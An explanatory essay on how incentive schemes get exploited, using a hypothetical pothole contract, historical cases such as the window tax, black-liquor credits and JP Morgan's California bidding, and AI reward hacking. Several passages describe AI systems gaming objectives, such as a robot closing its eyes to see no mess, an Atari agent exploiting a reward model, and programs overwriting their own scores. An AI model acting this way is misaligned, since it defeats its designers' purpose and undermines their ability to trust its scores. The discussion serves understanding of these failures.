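# Why formally designed incentives can still be exploited by capable agents

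## What is a loophole in an incentive scheme, and when is its harm bounded?

An incentive scheme is a rule that rewards or penalizes an agent for what it visibly does or brings about. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Tax codes, procurement contracts, exchange rules and bonus plans are incentive schemes, and so are the objectives that developers use to train AI systems. The designer is whoever sets the scheme, such as a legislature, regulator, employer, market operator or AI developer. A loophole is a course of action that satisfies the scheme as written but defeats the designer's purpose.

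Designers can seldom reward exactly what they want, because they cannot observe it or cannot write it down. They reward a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. They also rely on a model, which is a set of assumptions, many unstated, about what the agent can do, what effort or resources each action takes, and how the rest of the world responds. A model error is a difference between these assumptions and the world in which the agent acts.

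In a hypothetical example, a city pays a road contractor 50 euros for every pothole it fills. Filling a hole costs the contractor 20 euros, so it makes a profit of 30 euros on each hole caused by traffic and weather. In the city's model, only traffic and weather create potholes. But the contractor owns drills and can make a new hole for 10 euros. It then makes a profit of 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 euros on each hole it both makes and fills, and nothing in the contract forbids this.

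Since 20 is less than 30, a contractor with limited crews fills the worn holes first. While there are plenty of them, the city sees the behaviour it hoped for. The problem starts only when worn holes run short, so a trial run in a badly worn district would not reveal it.

### Where loopholes come from

The pothole contract can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

The proxy may differ from the goal. The city wants safe, smooth roads but pays for the number of fillings. A contractor can raise that number with genuine fillings by repairing shallow dips on quiet streets near the depot and leaving the deep holes on the ring road. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how machine-learning systems cause accidents, describes the same difficulty with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot can check that an office is clean only through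 imperfect sensors, so its designers may end up rewarding it for seeing no mess, which it can achieve by closing its eyes.

The agent may have actions that the designer did not list, such as making holes. Once the city has thought of this one, it can easily fix the scheme by paying between 20 and 30 euros per hole, so that filling a worn hole is still profitable but making a new one is not. At 25 euros, the contractor earns 5 on a worn hole and loses 5 on a made one. This fix deals only with the action the city thought of. Amodei and colleagues expect a workable exploit to become more likely as the agent grows more complex and has more strategies available, much as bugs become more likely as a program grows. This argument rests on an analogy rather than a measurement, but it is plausible.

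The environment may behave differently than the designer assumed. The price of 25 euros is based on a cost of 10 euros for breaking the surface. Suppose a hard winter loosens the asphalt and that cost falls to 3 euros. A hole the contractor makes now earns 25 − 20 − 3 = 2 euros. The loophole is open again, although nobody has changed the contract and the contractor has learned no new trick.

Finally, separate rules may interact to create a loophole that an auditor would miss by examining each rule alone. Suppose the asphalt hardens, so breaking it costs 10 euros again, and the water department contributes 8 euros towards every inspection opening that a contractor digs to look for leaking pipes. A contractor who digs only for the contribution loses 2 euros, and one who makes and fills a hole only under the road contract loses 5. But a contractor who claims under both rules for the same hole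 collects 33 euros, spends 30 and keeps 3.

These sources of loopholes overlap. If the city could pay for smoothness directly, making holes would earn nothing, so the unlisted action does harm only because the proxy was imperfect. Separating the sources still helps in deciding whether to fix the measure, the list of actions, the cost estimates or the neighbouring rule.

### What a loophole is not

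In everyday speech a loophole is often a trick of wording. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) describe a father who tells his daughter to put the tablet down. She puts it down on the table and keeps playing. They surveyed 260 parents about 425 children, and the parents reported such behaviour, current or past, in 60% of the children, starting at around five or six. In a second study, 55 adults judged that a child who uses a loophole gets into less trouble than one who simply disobeys, which is presumably a large part of why children use loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) applies this narrower sense to AI systems. In one example, a user asks for "some" of a set of items, plainly meaning several, and a model with a competing instruction to keep as many as possible hands over one.

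Careful drafting can close loopholes of that kind, but it doesn't help with the pothole contract, where nobody is misreading the words "pothole filled". Not every gap in a text is a loophole in the sense used here. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of the airline and retail policies in a test of AI agents, and classes 17 of the 18 problems it catalogued as loopholes, meaning places where an ambiguous or silent policy allows more than one valid reading. An agent that follows a defensible reading in such a place can lose marks without defeating anyone's purpose.

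A contractor who bills for filling 900 holes after filling only 600 has broken the contract, which is fraud rather than a loophole. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, makes the same distinction. Its *Introduction to tax avoidance* describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law", whereas evasion, according to its *No safe havens 2019* (2019), is always illegal. An act can also violate the letter of a rule but not its spirit, for instance when the rule's author never considered the situation. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which concerns language models' refusal to help people get around bad rules, has a category for such acts. A contractor who fills a dangerous hole just outside the contract area would be an example.

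The line between a loophole and a breach is harder to see in advance than these definitions suggest. HMRC also warns that most avoidance schemes do not work, and reports winning around nine in ten avoidance cases heard in court. Many supposed loopholes therefore turn out to have been breaches. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, describes a scale of consequences. People who carefully and honestly believed they had found a legal way not to pay, but lost in court, owe the tax and interest but no penalty, while those who knew they owed the tax and hid the money have committed a crime.

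Tampering with the measurement is different from exploiting a loophole. The contractor might bribe the inspector, or edit the spreadsheet in which the city keeps its count. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering in AI systems. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the objective rewards, so the remedy is a better objective. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, so the remedy is better security around the software, the hardware and the human feedback. The law usually covers tampering by a human contractor, since bribery is a breach whatever the contract contains. An AI training objective often has no such law behind it. If a program can overwrite its own score, training rewards it for doing so just as it would for raising the score in any other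 way.

The remaining case is honest incompetence. A crew that packs the asphalt badly leaves the city with poor roads, but it gains nothing from the failure, and better training would fix the problem. Leike and colleagues point out that an AI system can likewise behave badly under a correct objective because it explored too little or its training stalled. Such failures can far outweigh clever ones. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes 1% of the tax that went unpaid in Britain in 2023–24, about £0.7 billion, to avoidance, compared with 31% to failure to take reasonable care, 15% to error and 14% to evasion. HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative, but failure to take reasonable care was again the largest cause, at 35%, in the provisional figures for the following year, published in *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026).

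Whether a course of action is a loophole depends on its relation to the rule and the rule's purpose, not on whether the agent intends harm or intends anything at all.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and mechanism design

The best-known general statement about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it, both in the 1990s.

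"Collapse" covers several different things. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. In terms of potholes:

- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so a city that promotes the crew with the most fillings is partly promoting whoever had the easiest district.
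- Extremal: the relationship changes outside the usual range. Four hundred fillings a year may go with good roads, while forty thousand suggest that something is destroying them.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the one producing the other. Careful crews keep tidy logbooks and also mend roads well, but paying for tidy logbooks mends nothing.
- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy, as the contractor with the drill does.

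Only the adversarial case requires an agent who responds to the scheme; the others can occur even when a designer is choosing among options by their scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Each score reflects some amount of the goal plus some discrepancy. If huge discrepancies almost never occur, an option with a very high score probably contains a good deal of the goal. If they are merely uncommon, the very highest scores come mostly from options with huge discrepancies, and a determined search will find those options. A designer can learn little about the tail from past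 records, because it consists of cases that have hardly ever happened.

In AI, this is called reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective by means its designers did not intend. It arises most readily in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. Amodei and colleagues give an example similar to the pothole contractor, in which a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes makes messes to clean. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experimental result from Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model (a program trained on human feedback to score play) and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its true game score fell sharply.

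*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. Its case studies suggest that large models trained on internet data still have these failures and can make them worse. Because the anecdotes were chosen for surprising researchers, they are good evidence that the failures are varied but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

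Mechanism design is the branch of economics that tries to get the rules right at the start. It begins with the outcome the designer wants and derives rules under which self-interested agents produce it. A scheme is incentive compatible if, in the designer's model, each agent does best by behaving as intended. The price of 25 euros per pothole is incentive compatible in a model where breaking the road costs 10 euros, but not in one where it costs 3.

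### When the harm is bounded

The city may instead accept that it can't foresee every loophole and limit the damage. Suppose it keeps the original price of 50 euros per hole but pays for at most 1,000 holes a year. It then pays at most 50,000 euros a year, whatever the contractor does. A "bounded loophole" (not an established technical term) is a loophole, possibly undiscovered, that cannot cause a loss greater than a loss bound. A loss bound is a limit stated in advance, together with the conditions under which it holds.

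Suppose 400 holes appear through wear that year. The contractor fills them, makes and fills another 600, and collects the full 50,000 euros, of which 30,000 paid for nothing the city wanted. The cap has limited what the city spends, but not how much damage the contractor may do in making each hole. Six hundred stretches of sound asphalt now have patches in them, and if a drill goes through a gas main, the city's loss from that isn't limited to 50,000 euros. So any bound on loss has to specify which loss it covers.

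A bound on the harm must also state its assumptions. Amodei and colleagues note that a designer may need to cap an AI system's total reward rather than its reward per time step. In the city's case, a cap of 1,000 holes a month would still allow payments of 600,000 euros a year. They add that a cap can rule out rare strategies with enormous payoffs but cannot stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes, because that trick earns only an ordinary reward.

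The number of agents matters for the same reason. If the cap applies to each contractor and the city hires five, the city pays at most 250,000 euros. But if a contractor can register new companies at will, and each may claim up to the cap, the city's spending has no fixed limit.

Formal verification can make part of such a bound very reliable. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification (a precise statement of what the system must do) under stated assumptions about its environment. The city could commission a proof that its payment software never releases more than 50,000 euros in a year. The proof would assume that no money reaches contractors by another route, and it would not cover the condition of the roads.

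Damage is harder to cap than payment because the designer makes the payments but doesn't directly control the damage. Amodei and colleagues consider giving an AI system a limited budget of impact on its surroundings, but impact is hard to define. A penalty on every departure from the starting state would lead the system to resist changes that other people make, and even changes that would have happened anyway. The city has the same problem on a smaller scale. To bound the harm to its roads, it needs a limit on how many holes its contractors can make and on how much damage each hole can do.

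## How have official rules and incentives been exploited?

Governments and market operators have run real versions of the pothole contract for centuries. Exploiting a window tax, a rat bounty, a fuel credit or a carbon-credit programme took little expertise. But the rules for California's electricity market and for bank capital were mathematical, and the firms subject to them employed people to study them.

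### Windows and rat tails

England began to tax houses by their windows in 1696, when William III needed money for a war and a recoinage. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) traces the tax's history and measures its effects. Parliament meant it as a tax on property. Large houses tend to have many windows, and an assessor could count the windows from the street, whereas the older hearth tax had sent collectors into homes to count fireplaces. But windows were a poor proxy for wealth even before anyone responded to the tax. Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that a country house rented for £10 could have more windows than a London house rented for £500.

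The window tax rates that Parliament set in 1747 gave people good reason to have fewer windows, although Parliament had also assumed, in effect, that they would keep the ones they had. The occupant of a house with nine windows or fewer paid nothing for them. With 10 to 14 windows the occupant paid 6 pence for each, with 15 to 19 windows 9 pence, and with 20 or more a shilling (12 pence). The tenth window therefore cost 60 pence a year, because it made the other nine taxable as well. The fifteenth raised the bill from 84 pence to 135, and the twentieth from 171 to 240.

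Oates and Schwab collected window tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. Of these houses, 18.8% had exactly nine windows, compared with 4.2% each for eight and ten. Similarly, 17.7% had 14 windows and only 1.6% had 15. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample, of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The comparison is imperfect because the second sample comes from different counties, but local building habits are unlikely to explain why the peak moved with the tax threshold.

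Permanently bricking up a window was lawful, and it lowered the occupant's window tax bill while leaving the property much the same. Other responses were closer to evasion. Some householders blocked their windows until the assessor had gone and then reopened them. Others put a few sacks of grain in a living room so that it would pass as exempt commercial space. The 1747 act set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on that window, and evasion apparently fell. The fine didn't apply to windows that stayed blocked, and people continued to avoid the tax this way until Parliament repealed it in 1851, 155 years after it began.

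Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households whose choices roughly matched the Ludlow records. The tax cut the average number of windows from 16.2 to 14.1 and imposed a deadweight loss, meaning harm to taxpayers beyond the money the government collects, equal to 13.4% of revenue. They claim only the right order of magnitude, and the figure probably leaves out some of the worst harm. They valued a missing window at what the household would have paid for it, but in large city tenements the landlord owed the tax and blocked up the windows, while the tenants lived in the dark. Doctors blamed the lack of ventilation for typhus and other diseases. One doctor traced a 1781 epidemic in Carlisle, which killed 52 people, to a house where six poor families had closed every window they could do without, though an eighteenth-century diagnosis like this should be treated with some caution.

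In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi tried to keep out bubonic plague by paying one cent for each rat tail delivered. Officials assumed that each tail came from a dead rat, but then they began to notice live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals so they could breed and supply more. Most of what is known about the episode comes from the historian Michael Vann. Made in China Journal's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* presents his research in an interview. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann describes the episode as a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

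Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* repeats a figure of 20,112 rats killed on 21 June 1902 but describes the records as disorganized and incomplete. The numbers are therefore poorly supported, and nobody can say what share of the bounties was paid for rats that were still alive. The Hanoi case is still better documented than the more famous one about cobras in British India.

Both proxies failed, but they would have needed different fixes. Paying for whole rats would have stopped people from releasing tailless ones, although they could still have bred rats for the bounty. No new definition of "window" would have fixed the window tax (though people were still asking the Chancellor for one in 1850), because taxpayers could cheaply change the thing the assessor counted.

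### Black liquor and waste gas

In 2007 the US Congress expanded a tax credit meant to encourage alternative motor fuels. The credit offered firms 50 cents for each gallon of renewable fuel they blended with a fossil fuel such as diesel. According to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, the projected cost was $61 million a year.

Pulp mills had burned black liquor, a renewable liquid produced when wood is turned into pulp, for power since the 1930s. Mixed with some diesel, it counted as an alternative fuel mixture, and the Internal Revenue Service accepted the mills' claims for the tax credit. Congress had expected firms to add renewable fuel to diesel. It had not been thinking about pulp mills, which instead added diesel to a renewable fuel they were already burning.

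IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills* reports that one company received a cheque for $71 million for a single month, which at 50 cents a gallon implies about 142 million gallons. The Sun Journal reported a preliminary congressional estimate of $3.3 billion, or 54 times the projection. Recycling Today, a trade magazine, later passed on an estimate of $7–8 billion by the end of 2009. That estimate came from the European paper industry's trade association, whose members competed with the subsidized mills and had reason to exaggerate, but it wasn't far off. Pulp-PaperWorld (2010) put the total reported by 21 listed companies at $6.5 billion, more than 100 times the projected annual cost, and privately owned producers such as Georgia-Pacific did not have to disclose what they received.

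Congress noticed within months, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Comments on the Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit*, dated 11 June 2009, concerned a proposal to exclude black liquor. But the mills kept claiming the credit until it expired as scheduled on 31 December 2009, and in November a House bill proposed letting them claim it permanently. After the credit expired, the companies used a different biofuel credit to cut their taxes for 2010 and later years by hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits*. The fuel at stake included some that had not qualified for the first credit. Weyerhaeuser, a timber and paper company, said it had produced about 238 million gallons of black liquor in early 2009 that did not qualify as a mixture.

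The mills were paid for something they would have done anyway, but some chemical plants were paid to do something worse under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon markets.

The Joint Implementation programme let a project that cut emissions in one industrialized country earn credits, which buyers elsewhere could count towards their own limits. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and it warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. A plant that destroyed one tonne therefore received thousands of credits. The designers assumed that a plant's ordinary business determined how much of the gas it produced, so the credits would affect only whether the plant destroyed the gas or released it.

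Suppose a plant earns *c* credits, each worth *p*, for destroying a tonne of waste gas, and destroying it costs *d*. The plant will destroy the gas it has if *cp* is greater than *d*, as the designers intended. But if making an extra tonne of waste gas costs *m*, the plant also profits from producing gas just to destroy it whenever *cp* is greater than *d* + *m*. When *c* is in the thousands, even a low credit price can satisfy both conditions. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* explains that credits for HFC-23 and another gas, SF6, could be worth more than the cost of destroying the gases. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that for some gases the revenue could even exceed the cost of making the plant's main product.

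The carbon-market researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that plants in Russia produced extra waste gas to earn carbon credits. Crediting began in 2008. In 2011, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. The safeguards had kept the plants from earning credits on additional waste, so the timing suggests that they raised production to earn more credits. At two or more of the plants, waste gas increased without a matching increase in the product that generates it.

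This matches the example of the pothole contractor's drill almost exactly, including the profit calculation. The harm is harder to quantify. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition study finds* estimates that credits for about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide may not represent real reductions, but that total covers every kind of Joint Implementation project, and the gas plants account for only part of it. The European Union adopted restrictions on the use of industrial-gas credits in June 2011, which closed off the largest market for them, but the researchers' evidence on the Russian plants did not appear until 2015.

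### Electricity bids in California

California's grid operator, CAISO, buys electricity in two rounds. In the day-ahead market, its software uses plants' bids to choose which will run in each hour of the next day. In the real-time market, it adjusts that plan shortly before delivery. Plants normally receive the market price. But a gas plant can't run steadily below a certain minimum output, and the market price may be lower than its bid. CAISO then makes up the difference with a payment called bid cost recovery. If a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the market price is $30, CAISO adds $20. The designers assumed that generators would bid to earn money by selling power, and that this payment would insure those who did so in good faith.

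When JP Morgan took over the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several old gas plants in southern California. The rent was about $170 million a year, and the plants typically cost more to run than the market price of $30–35 per MWh. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled its case against JP Morgan's energy-trading subsidiary, reports that the traders took on two more units at Huntington Beach in January 2010, partly to learn how the market worked. They tried various ways of bidding for eight months, and the units lost money.

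On 8 September 2010 they began a new strategy. It had four steps.

1. A plant's bid had two parts. For its minimum output, 91 megawatts at Huntington Beach, it asked for a lump sum, which could be up to twice the estimated cost. JP Morgan asked for the maximum, $8,199 an hour, or about $90 per MWh. For output between 91 megawatts and the maximum of about 225, it bid minus $30 per MWh, the lowest bid allowed. In other words, it offered to pay CAISO to take the power.
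2. The negative bids made the whole plant look cheap. An hour at full output appeared to cost $8,199 − (134 × $30) = $4,179, or less than $19 per MWh. CAISO's software therefore often scheduled the plant for the next day.
3. In the real-time market JP Morgan offered to buy back everything above the minimum, at about 120% of the day-ahead price. The real-time price was usually a little lower than that, so the offer succeeded and the plant ran at 91 megawatts. It never generated the cheap power that had won it a place in the schedule.
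4. The formula for bid cost recovery included a factor for how much of its scheduled output above the minimum a plant had delivered, from 1 for all of it to 0 for none. At 0, most of the deduction for the negative bids disappeared. CAISO owed the full $90 per MWh for the minimum output, and JP Morgan also kept its market revenue for the same energy.

On 22 September 2010, one of the units sold $143,930 of power in the day-ahead market, spent $71,968 buying some of it back and spent $106,567 on gas and operations, for a loss of $34,605. Bid cost recovery payments of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382 for the day. Over about six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in bid cost recovery, for a profit of $27 million before rent.

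The loophole came from the way these rules interacted. Taken separately, the rules were mostly reasonable. Plants need some protection against starting up at a loss. The allowance of twice the estimated cost presumably left room for bad estimates, and a plant that CAISO turned down in real time arguably shouldn't lose its compensation for that. The traders could find the loophole by submitting bids and reading the daily reports of what CAISO had scheduled and paid for. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that after testing a strategy, the traders could usually predict how the software would respond.

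CAISO asked FERC for a change to its rules on 25 March 2011, a little over six months after the strategy began, and FERC approved it. But the traders had other strategies, including one they started in April that relied on how the market separated one day from the next. They bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day, and CAISO's software scheduled the plants at high output. The following day they submitted a price of $999 per MWh for the hours from midnight to 2 a.m., when power was worth about $12. A large gas plant can't drop to its minimum output instantly, so the software scheduled the plants while they slowed down, and CAISO paid $999 per MWh for power it had no other reason to buy. The designers had made an error about the environment by treating consecutive days as separate problems, when a plant's physical state carries over from one day to the next.

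Other strategies exploited the same physical limits. In one, the traders offered power at any price in every third hour and at $73–98 in the hours between, knowing the plants could not switch off and on again in time. In another, they sold a grid-balancing service that requires a plant to run well above its minimum, then submitted energy bids of $999 that led the software to turn the plant down. CAISO's staff had to order the plant back up by hand so it could provide the service, and those orders paid $999 per MWh.

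Some of the JP Morgan traders' attempts failed. In October 2010 they waited until MISO, the Midwest grid operator, had scheduled a plant for the last four hours of a Sunday. They then changed the plant's declared minimum running time for the Monday from four hours to 20 and raised its price to $1,000. They stood to receive about $2.5 million for burning $123,000 of gas, but a member of MISO's staff overrode the software. JP Morgan's own compliance staff wrote that the running time violated MISO's rules, so this attempt was a breach rather than the use of a loophole. In February 2011 the traders tried bids that alternated between low and high every hour. They lost $139,000 in a day because MISO's software withheld compensation for the hours in which a plant was ramping up or down.

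The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) counted 12 bidding strategies that JP Morgan used between September 2010 and November 2012. JP Morgan started ten of them while FERC's enforcement staff were already investigating. The grid operators CAISO and MISO had to file five rule changes in response. FERC could also act against bids that broke no specific rule, because it enforces a general ban on market manipulation. In July 2013 JP Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

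### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital than regulators want, because safety nets such as deposit insurance let them pass part of the risk to others. Basel I, the international standard of 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups and set one capital requirement for each. Within a group, a riskier loan paid more interest but needed no more capital, so a bank gained by choosing riskier borrowers.

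Basel II, introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by basing the capital requirement for each loan on its risk. Regulators didn't know the risk of each loan, so they let large banks estimate it with their own models. The most important estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to pay within the next year, and a higher estimate means a higher capital requirement. The proxy for risk was now a number the bank itself produced. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

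Regulators were aware of the danger. In Germany, a bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before the supervisor would approve it, and had to revalidate it every year afterwards. The supervisor approved models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. These staggered approvals allowed Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) to run something close to an experiment in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*.

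During the changeover, two banks could each have a loan to the same company, one already under the new rules and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but the estimate determined the capital requirement only for the loan under the new rules. For the same company in the same year, estimates under the new rules were 22–29% lower. At the median estimated default probability of 0.38%, a gap of that size changes the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

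The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that they were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. In the later version, they made a rough calculation that replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital the banks needed by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This implies that the banks held about €46 billion against these loans, when they would have needed about €80 billion under the formula with accurate inputs.

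Low estimates alone don't prove gaming, because the data run to 2012 and include the financial crisis, which could have surprised an honest bank. But a surprise should have affected both banks lending to the same company, and estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias. Banks also charged more on loans under the new rules than on their other loans, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier, even though their reported estimates did not reflect it. The underestimates were largest where the incentive was strongest, among the safest borrowers, for whom the formula is steepest and a small cut in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Reported risk was also lower at banks that were short of capital, even for the same company in the same period.

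How the banks did it is less clear, and Behn and colleagues say that their findings are not about outright fraud. Banks' estimates for existing borrowers didn't fall noticeably when those borrowers moved to the new rules. The gap appeared in new loans. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers also know things that are in no database, such as doubts about a company's management, and have less reason to enter bad news once it raises the capital charge. Supervisors can't easily detect such omissions. They had also tested the models on data from a time when banks gained nothing from low estimates, so the tests couldn't show how banks would behave once low estimates benefited them.

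The designers wrongly assumed that a bank's estimates would stay accurate after its capital requirements came to depend on them. The gap was also wider where banks had more discretion. The results were much stronger for banks that estimated both the probability of default and how much they would lose in one than for banks that estimated only the probability.

Because the systems were expensive, only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data adopted the new approach, but these were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. A rule intended to make the financial system safer shifted business to the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The problem remained in 2012, when the data end, five years after the reform. The next standard, Basel III, kept the banks' models but gave banks less discretion and limited how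 far a model can reduce the capital requirement.

Behn and colleagues quote the economist Edward Kane, who wrote in 1977 that regulation and market adaptation "chase each other round and round". The move from Basel I to Basel II fits this description well, because fixing one loophole opened another.

### What the record leaves out

Even the exploited schemes did part of what their designers wanted. The window tax raised money for a century and a half, and Oates and Schwab estimated that the additional harm was small compared with the revenue. Under Basel II, large banks increased their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped, although the estimates were least reliable for those companies. In the electricity markets, the monitors at CAISO and MISO referred a series of suspicious practices to FERC, all of which turned out to be JP Morgan's. Many other generators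 were bidding under the same rules, but either they hadn't found the loopholes, they had chosen not to use them, or nobody caught them.

That uncertainty affects the whole historical record, which contains only the loopholes that somebody found. Finding them depended on particular circumstances. CAISO had a market monitor with access to every bid. The German study needed a central-bank register of individual loans and a reform introduced in stages. The black-liquor total covers only publicly traded companies. A bank that skews its estimates in a country without such a register, or a trader who takes $50,000 a month where JP Morgan took millions, would probably go undetected.

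A collection of cases like this one is biased in two ways. It leaves out undiscovered loopholes, so it undercounts them. It also leaves out schemes that work, because few people write about a subsidy that did what it was supposed to do, and this makes incentives look worse than they are. We can't calculate how far these errors cancel out.

The bias also makes the time to discovery look shorter than it is, because the average leaves out any loophole that has stayed open for 20 years without anyone noticing. CAISO responded to the first strategy in about six months, and Congress was discussing black liquor soon after the mills began claiming the credit, but in both cases the sums were large enough to stand out in somebody's accounts.

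The cases therefore don't show how many schemes have loopholes or how much a typical loophole costs. They do show that each of the four sources of loopholes occurs in practice, and that careful design by knowledgeable people didn't prevent loopholes in Basel II or the California market.

### Which losses had a ceiling

Most of these rules limited the reward per unit, which did not cap the total because the agents had a good deal of control over the number of units. Hanoi paid one cent per tail, and Congress paid 50 cents per gallon. CAISO let a plant bid no more than twice its estimated cost for minimum output, and no more than $750 per MWh, later $1,000, for output above the minimum. The traders at Huntington Beach kept every bid in their first strategy within the limit of twice the estimated cost and still collected $34.6 million.

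A few losses were limited for other reasons. A householder could save no more than the tax on the house, so the treasury could not lose more than it had expected to raise from windows, but nothing limited the damage to people's health. The mills could claim the fuel credit only for the black liquor they produced, a limit that Congress had neither chosen nor estimated. The only limit Congress had set in advance was the credit's expiry date, which ended the claims without anyone having to prove abuse or win a vote. The companies then moved on to another credit.

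The Russian gas projects had the most useful kind of limit, a cap on the quantity that could earn credits. The cap seems to have worked while it was in place. But the operators could remove it from their own documents, and production rose as soon as they did.

The remaining losses stopped, or at least shrank, when someone intervened. Parliament repealed the window tax, regulators tightened the rules on banks' models, and CAISO and MISO repeatedly changed their rules. Without these changes, the losses in California might have continued for years. In October 2010, a month after the first strategy began, the traders sent colleagues a spreadsheet with what FERC's settlement calls a "blue sky" estimate. They could earn between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion after rent and operating costs if all of the California plants kept making similar bids and receiving similar schedules until 2018. The estimate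 was optimistic, but nothing in CAISO's rules would have capped the total at a lower amount.

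## Can courts and regulators close loopholes by enforcing a rule's purpose?

FERC enforces a general ban on market manipulation, so it could pursue JP Morgan over bids that broke no specific rule. Many legal systems have similar provisions, which let a judge treat an act that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose as a violation. If judges could do this reliably and in time, designers would not have to foresee every loophole.

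### Fraud on the law

The idea of enforcing a rule's purpose dates back at least to Roman law. In the early third century, the jurist Paul distinguished someone who does what a statute forbids from someone who obeys its words but evades its meaning. He wrote that the second person acts in fraud of the law. One Senate decree barred moneylenders from recovering cash lent to a son still under his father's legal authority. A lender might try to get around it by lending grain, wine or oil for the son to sell, but Paul's contemporary Ulpian held that the son should still be protected.

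The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But Congress had exempted corporate reorganizations, so a company could move assets into a second company with the same owner, and the owner could receive the second company's shares tax-free.

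On 18 September Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued its own shares to her. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333. She reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was taxed less than a dividend would have been.

Every step of Evelyn Gregory's transaction matched the statute's definition of a reorganization. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her, reasoning that Congress had drafted the provision so carefully that it must have meant exactly what it wrote. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand agreed that nobody has "even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes" but ruled against her. The Supreme Court upheld his decision in 1935.

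The Court set Gregory's motive aside and asked whether the transaction itself was "the thing which the statute intended", which it took to be the reorganization of a business. Averill had lasted six days and done no business, so the transaction was only a dividend delivered indirectly. The pothole contractor would fail the same test, because the city's payment is the only reason to drill a hole in a sound road.

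The test can also catch purchases that the legislature wanted. Some people would have no reason to buy solar panels without a tax credit, but a legislature that offers the credit wants them to. A court therefore has to decide what the legislature was trying to encourage in order to apply the test.

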